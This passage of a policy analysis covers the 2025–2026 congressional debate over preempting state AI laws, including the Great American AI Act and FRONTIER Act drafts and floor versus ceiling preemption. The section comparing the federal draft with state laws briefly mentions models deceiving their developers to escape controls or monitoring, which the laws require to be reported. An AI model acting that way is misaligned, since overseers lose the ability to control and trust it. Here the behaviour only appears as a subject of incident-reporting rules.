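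These Democrats also doubt that Congress would replace the state laws it overrode. In a November 2025 letter to Democratic colleagues, Senators Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren cited Congress's "repeated failure" to pass technology regulations and called the moratorium a "multi-year holiday from state oversight" (Markey and Warren, 2025). Blackburn had made the same complaint about Congress's inaction on online privacy and child safety when she abandoned her compromise with Cruz.

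Both sides cite the history of privacy law. Obernolte concludes from it that Congress must act before the states do, while Markey and Warren conclude that if states have to stop, nobody will act. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, adds in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that technology companies often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them the uniform rules they now ask for. If so, the industry is partly responsible for the patchwork.

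The opponents also objected to the procedure. Markey and Warren asked Senate Democrats to vote against any defense bill that contained the moratorium, which was a serious threat because the bill needed Democratic votes. Ross's group wanted the House to consider AI bills under "regular order," which means working on them in committee and debating them separately instead of adding them late to a must-pass bill. This objection does not apply to a stand-alone AI bill.

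Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, responded to the arguments about start-ups and China in *Ranking Member Raskin's Opening Statement at Hearing on Federal Preemption* (Raskin, 2025). He quoted Bria, an AI start-up, which had told the committee that companies need rules to raise money and win customers' trust. One company's statement is weak evidence, though no weaker than the endorsements Cruz's committee had collected. On China, Raskin rejected the assumption that the country must "become more like China to compete with China." He thought safer products would sell better abroad, but he offered no evidence for this.

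State officials of both parties also opposed federal preemption. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged congressional leaders to reject a moratorium, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Forty attorneys general had signed a similar letter that spring.

Few of these Democrats ruled out preemption forever. The Progressive Caucus's position applied only to the defense bill. Clarke and her colleagues took the most sweeping position, warning in their letter against "any kind of preemption," but even they described state laws as the only recourse "unless and until Congress acts in a comprehensive manner."

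### Democrats who would accept a national standard

On the day Clarke released her letter, Ted Lieu said he did not oppose federal preemption. He told a conference in Washington that a state-by-state patchwork was inefficient and "not ideal," but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing." He thought states were justified in acting until Congress set a reasonable standard. He was assembling a bill from bipartisan proposals and saw transparency as one of the clearest areas of agreement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

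Third Way, a center-left think tank, went furthest. Ruth Whittaker, its technology director, agreed with Trump that the country needs one federal standard for AI development. She wanted Congress to pass a comprehensive safety framework that would also "eliminate the patchwork of state laws regulating AI developers" (*Statement on Republican Efforts to Block State AI Laws*, 2025). Her proposal covers companies that build AI models, and she did not ask Congress to override state laws on how employers, landlords or insurers use AI.

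Elected Democrats were more guarded. Lofgren had called for a federal standard only in general terms. Foushee, who chairs the New Democrat Coalition's AI task force, invited Republicans to help write "a federal regulatory framework" in *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration's Unconstitutional Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2025). But she did not say the framework should override state laws, and she accused Trump of trampling states' rights. Her statement commits the New Democrats to much less than Third Way's proposal would.

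Lieu's condition is almost word for word the one Obernolte had set ten months earlier. Their bipartisan task force had unanimously approved more than 80 recommendations. Route Fifty noted that the task force's report credited preemption with "uniformity and clarity" and state regulation with flexibility and useful experiments. In February 2026 Obernolte said he believed Democrats agreed with him on the need for a federal framework and that the two parties might differ over exemptions. This understates the disagreement, because Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" federal standard, while Third Way would give up state laws on developers only in return for a comprehensive standard.

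### Why they signed the same letters

Democrats did not have to choose between these positions in 2025, because Republicans were offering preemption without a federal standard. The November letter that Doris Matsui organized is better evidence of Democratic agreement on preemption than the party's united vote against the budget bill, which was about much more than AI. The letter's 81 signers included Lieu, Foushee and Lori Trahan, as well as the leading progressives Greg Casar, Pramila Jayapal and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

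The signers opposed blocking state laws "without any meaningful federal alternative in place" and offered to work on "robust federal legislation" (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They praised SB 53, California's new safety law for the largest AI companies, partly because it could be aligned with a future national standard. Members could sign this whether they wanted states to keep their authority permanently or would trade it for strong federal rules. Six months later, Trahan released a draft with Obernolte that would have overridden some state laws.

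The signers also wrote that the American people "reject" preemption, but their evidence did not establish this. They cited a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans and independents, said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The letter does not give the sample size. More importantly, the result does not show which level of government people want to make the rules, so the 80 percent could easily include people who want one federal law to replace fifty state ones.

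### How many state laws there are

Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state AI bills as evidence of a patchwork of state laws. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a study for the conservative Institute for Family Studies, reports that David Sacks cited 1,200 state bills in 2026 as a sign of "fifty states going in fifty different directions." But most bills never become law, and many that do place no duties on AI companies.

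The totals depend on what each group counts. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* and the New York University tally in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) cover everything related to AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI.

| Source | What it counts | Introduced in 2025 | Enacted in 2025 |
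|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | All AI-related bills | 1,208 | 144 |
| Brennen | AI laws, not counting data center laws | Not given | 159 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | 20 (includes bills awaiting signature) |
| Hayden | Laws that directly regulate AI companies | Not given | 26 |

Hayden also examined 276 laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 of them, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI. Another 82 dealt with deepfakes, and 43 were budget measures, some of which paid for AI courses at public universities.

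People with different politics agree that raw counts of state AI bills are misleading. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2025), Dean Ball, a former Trump White House official, said only a few dozen of more than 1,000 bills were substantive regulation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* that roughly 40 percent were not really about AI. He estimated that about 90 percent of the rest imposed no specific requirements on developers.

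This weakens the claim that companies face fifty AI rulebooks, but not the broader case for a national standard. A single California law can matter more to a developer than twenty budget measures. Bills aimed at the private sector also rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, and companies have to track bills that may pass as well as those that do. Hayden does not reject preemption, but he wants it narrow enough for states to keep stronger protections for children and consumers.

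The states have also been copying one another more than Sacks suggested. Brennen counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, in both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled states, and most built on laws that California and New York passed in 2025. They still differ on important points, such as whether a company must verify users' ages. Very few states regulate the developers of the most advanced models. California and New York require these developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois legislators have added yearly outside audits. None of this resembles the "50 Approvals" Trump complained about in a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Says He'll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025).

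Brennen described a "near total collapse" in 2026 of efforts to pass the kind of broad anti-discrimination laws that Trump and Cruz objected to most, with Colorado's retreat as the main example. States passed 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states passing them fell from 39 to 29. Federal pressure may have discouraged some legislatures, but Brennen could not find a clear pattern by party or by how much federal broadband money a state had at stake. Ten of the states without a new law were still in session.

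### What the laws cost

The cost figures that supporters cite do not measure what companies spend on state AI laws. R Street uses numbers from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. Engine estimated that even a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, while a typical start-up has about $55,000 a month to run on. A few such changes could hurt a start-up, but applying the figure to AI laws assumes that they would require similar work.

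The trade group ACT | The App Association projected the penalties a company could face if every state and the District of Columbia passed a law like Colorado's 2024 act, which set fines of up to $20,000 per violation. A company that complies would avoid these penalties, and the projection leaves out the cost of complying. Colorado replaced the act before it took effect.

Colorado offers better evidence that legislators took the costs seriously. In August 2025 they postponed the act after businesses and local governments complained about compliance costs, and the governor's office called its implementation "impending and costly," according to MeriTalk. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, conceded that small companies' concerns "may not be baseless" but replied that large companies would gain at least as much from preemption. Bloomberg Law's report that OpenAI, Google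 and Andreessen Horowitz led the months of lobbying before the executive order fits that view, although Andreessen Horowitz also invests in start-ups.

It is harder to judge whether state rules have slowed AI. The Center for American Progress noted that few of them had taken effect by November 2025, so they could hardly have done much damage by then. Trump's order itself described "trillions of dollars of investments" in the industry. Investment might have been higher without state laws, but that figure does not suggest that companies were already fleeing them. The argument about innovation and China makes more sense as a forecast that the harm will grow as more laws take effect and more states copy them.

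SB 53 does not fit that forecast well. According to Matsui's letter, Anthropic endorsed it, OpenAI said it was pleased that the law opened a path toward "harmonization with the federal government," and Meta called it a positive step. Companies sometimes praise a law because they fear a stricter one, and these three can afford lawyers. But SB 53 applies only to the largest developers, so it does not burden Obernolte's two people in a garage. They are more likely to run into state rules on chatbots, hiring software or disclosures to customers. Many of those rules govern how people use AI, an area Andreessen Horowitz would leave largely to the states.

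## How much should a federal AI law override? The bills of 2026

In 2026, members of Congress began proposing the federal AI rules that the moratorium had lacked, and had to decide what should happen to state laws on the same subjects. Ceiling preemption voids state laws that are stricter than the federal rule. Under floor preemption, the federal rule displaces weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force. The Center for American Progress (2025) gave the Clean Air Act as a model of a floor.

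Deadlines for reporting safety incidents show the difference. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers of the most advanced AI models 72 hours to report a serious incident. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. Suppose Congress set a national deadline of 7 days:

| Federal law | New York (now 72 hours) | California (now 15 days) | A state with no reporting law |
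|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Floor of 7 days | 72 hours | 7 days | 7 days |
| Moratorium with no federal standard | No enforceable deadline | No enforceable deadline | No deadline |

California would get faster reports under either a ceiling or a floor, because the federal deadline binds companies directly. The choice between them would affect only New York, where a ceiling would give companies four more days to report than the state's legislators wanted to allow, and a floor would leave the state's deadline in place.

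A ceiling can still be strict. If Congress set it at 24 hours, both states would get reports sooner than they do now. But if 24 hours turned out to be too long, Congress would have to shorten the deadline, because neither state could.

### The White House framework and the Great American AI Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that Trump's executive order had called for. Congress still had to turn it into a bill, and Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass one in the Senate. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

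Jay Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would join him on a preemption bill, according to the Institute for Law and AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, had prompted her to act. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Two more Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California, and two more Republicans joined them.

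The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on using or deploying one, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to undergo audits and publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

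Trahan's office described the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, but the draft did not make that distinction. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal version, though state legislatures could not have strengthened it until the three years ended.

Two other California laws would have lost more. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office objected that it covers open-source developers and start-ups as well as the largest companies, and preferred to require disclosure only from the developers of the most advanced models. SB 942 requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), voluntary federal standards developed by the National Institute of Standards and Technology would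 have replaced that requirement.

The exemption for laws on use was still a real concession to the states. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that many state AI laws would remain unaffected, including those on companion chatbots. Chatbot laws of this kind are among those states have passed most often in 2026.

### Who opposed the draft

The three co-chairs of Jeffries's Commission rejected the draft on the day it appeared, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be "the basis for productive dialogue" (House AI Commission, 2026). Their statement did not mention preemption or state laws, so it is not evidence that they would reject a better bill for overriding some state laws.

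Lieu, who stressed that the co-chairs were not speaking for party leaders, said five days later that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but that a sponsor first has to "build a consensus" among members and outside organizations, Roll Call reported.

Those organizations were more explicit about preemption. The AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of labor unions, opposed the draft's treatment of state laws. The American Civil Liberties Union, the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and 203 state legislators, whose own power to write laws was at stake, also opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. His group had begun running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before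 she released the text.

Carson's description fits the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but it fits state AI law as a whole less well, because the draft left alone laws on how AI is used and the ban would have expired. Bullock, writing for LawAI, considered the draft the best federal framework yet for the most advanced models, but thought its preemption so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written.

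Some Republicans were also unhappy. Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Steve Scalise supported preemption but looked to the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, for a bill.

Trahan defended the draft as a balance that would make the most powerful AI systems accountable "without smothering American innovation." She also said the draft was open to change, which was why it was released as a discussion draft.

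Lawmakers were meanwhile discussing another deal, which would pair preemption with child safety legislation. States could then lose laws on one subject in exchange for federal protection on another. A federal rule on children's use of chatbots, for example, would not set a deadline for developers to report the theft of a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

After seven weeks of comments, the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It became H.R. 9925 on July 23 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

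Section 9 replaced the broad ban on state development laws with a narrower one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The sponsors chose these areas because the act would impose federal duties in each.

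The section also had savings clauses, passages that list the kinds of state law a federal law leaves untouched. They protected:

- laws that apply generally, rather than to AI in particular;
- rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI;
- laws protecting minors;
- rules on how a state buys and uses AI itself.

This version would probably have left California's laws on training data and watermarks in place, since neither is about catastrophic risk. It would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The sponsors' summary lists all three as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws were safe. The summary gives no expiry date for the ban, whereas the June draft would have ended it after three years.

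In exchange, the states would have received federal protections that were stronger in some respects than those in the June draft. The largest developers would have had to hire a federally licensed organization to continuously assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. The Commerce Department could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a full one. It could have renewed the suspension only with a new finding.

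These changes won over some groups. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy, endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes congressional press statements. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Peters praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork." Carson was pleased that the sponsors had addressed "some of the critical concerns" but still objected to preemption, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*.

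The bill could also have freed companies from state rules before they knew what the federal ones required. It gave a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and the rules for outside verification, and agencies often miss such deadlines. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, said it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill also didn't tie the ban on state rules to the survival of the federal ones, so the ban might remain even if a court struck down the federal transparency requirements as a violation of free speech.

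### Trahan's move toward a floor

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan proposed a revision of the FRONTIER Act that moved toward floor preemption. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the revised bill would not override stronger state laws.

In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) attributed her update to months of feedback and to new risks, including AI systems that help build their own successors. The update would place outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require developers to report near misses, and let the government order specific corrections. She also defended state laws, writing that if Republicans had succeeded in 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would never have taken effect, and Illinois would not have the first state law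 requiring yearly independent audits.

Her own July bill had targeted the same three laws, although it would have replaced them with federal duties. Trahan wrote that its safety requirements had "once felt like the best we could hope for" under a Republican majority. The election is probably the main reason she changed her position on preemption. Critics had been arguing against a ceiling since before the June draft appeared, yet she kept one in July.

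Two other proposals from the same weeks match her position. Neither the MONITOR Act, written by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, nor the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer. Anthropic, by contrast, privately circulated a bill in Congress that would displace some state laws, according to critics who objected after Politico published it on October 16. Anthropic replied that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

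### What a floor would leave unsettled

Under a floor, someone has to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. That is easy with a single number, since 72 hours is stricter than 7 days. But laws usually differ in several ways at once. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June draft with SB 53 and the RAISE Act and found that the draft was stricter in some places and weaker in others. Developers would have had to report certain incidents even if no one had been hurt, which the state laws did not always require. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which the state laws cover. (The July bill added them.)

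Suppose a state's reporting rule sets a faster deadline than the federal law but lists fewer incidents. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might strike down the state's entire rule, while one who compared them provision by provision might keep the state's deadline for the incidents on its list and apply the federal deadline to the rest. Congress could settle this by naming the state laws it wanted to keep, but that would not cover laws that states pass later.

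Congress could also let an agency decide. Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who runs the program, and Trump has ordered the same department to list "onerous" state AI laws. Democrats who want a floor to protect those laws would have reason to leave the decision to the courts, even though lawsuits are slower.

Rules on developing AI are also hard to separate from rules on using it. A law about training data clearly concerns development, and one about how landlords use screening software clearly concerns use, but many laws are harder to classify. A state that forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm is regulating a product people use, but the developer may have to retrain the model to comply. Trahan's office placed part of California's watermarking law on the development side, although a watermark appears only when someone uses a model to produce something.

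The FRONTIER Act reduced this problem by listing the subjects that states could not regulate, but did not remove it. If a state required developers to get approval before releasing a powerful model, it could argue that section 9 allowed the requirement because it was neither a transparency rule nor a reporting rule. A company could reply that approval requires some kind of outside assessment, which section 9 reserved for the federal government.

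A more basic objection from supporters of preemption is that a floor does not give companies one rule. In the example above, a developer that operates nationwide would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline. It would probably build its reporting system around that deadline, because it could not always tell in the first three days which states an incident affected. New York would in effect set the national standard, much as supporters fear California does now.

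A strict floor would narrow these differences. If Congress required reports within 72 hours, New York and California would have the same deadline, and a state would need a reason to go further. Companies would gain some uniformity at first, but no guarantee that it would last. That guarantee may matter most to a company deciding where to invest over ten years. Democrats who don't trust Congress to update its rules have reason to refuse it, because states couldn't go further if the federal rules became outdated.

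### What Congress can pass

The December 2026 defense bill does not appear to include preemption, which Republican leaders tried to add to the previous year's bill. In early December, the dispute over AI in the bill was about stricter limits on exports of advanced chips, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Republicans control both chambers until January and could try again, but they would need votes from Senate Democrats, who can expect a better bargaining position within weeks.

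In 2027, a united Democratic majority can pass any AI bill in the House. The Senate is harder because of its 60-vote threshold. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) estimated on the morning after the election that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Democrats could avoid that threshold through budget reconciliation, but the Byrd Rule, which threatened the moratorium, would also threaten safety standards.

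Any bill would then go to Trump, who can veto it, as Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted and Hashim's estimates held, Democrats would need votes from 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

Hashim was nonetheless optimistic. He expected Congress to pass a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with "narrower preemption language." He thought Trump might sign it because he hates losing and because AI companies would soften their opposition. That is possible, but Trump has repeatedly asked for a single, light federal standard, and as recently as September he preferred a voluntary agreement with the industry. Winning over four Republican senators may be easier than getting Trump to sign, since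 some conservatives dislike preemption as much as Democrats do.

Democrats will also have to agree among themselves. Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the Energy and Commerce Committee, wants a "bold agenda" to "rein in Big Tech" (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Progressives such as Greg Casar of Texas want to curb the development of superintelligence. Peters, who sponsored both of Trahan's bills with Obernolte, has called the discussion of AI so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact."

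Blocking preemption will be much easier for Democrats than passing a law of their own. If Congress does nothing in 2027, SB 53 stays in force and the RAISE Act takes effect on schedule, unless the administration successfully challenges them in court. Democrats who mainly want to protect state laws can therefore wait, but those who want federal safety rules soon may have to offer Trump and a few Republican senators some preemption in exchange.
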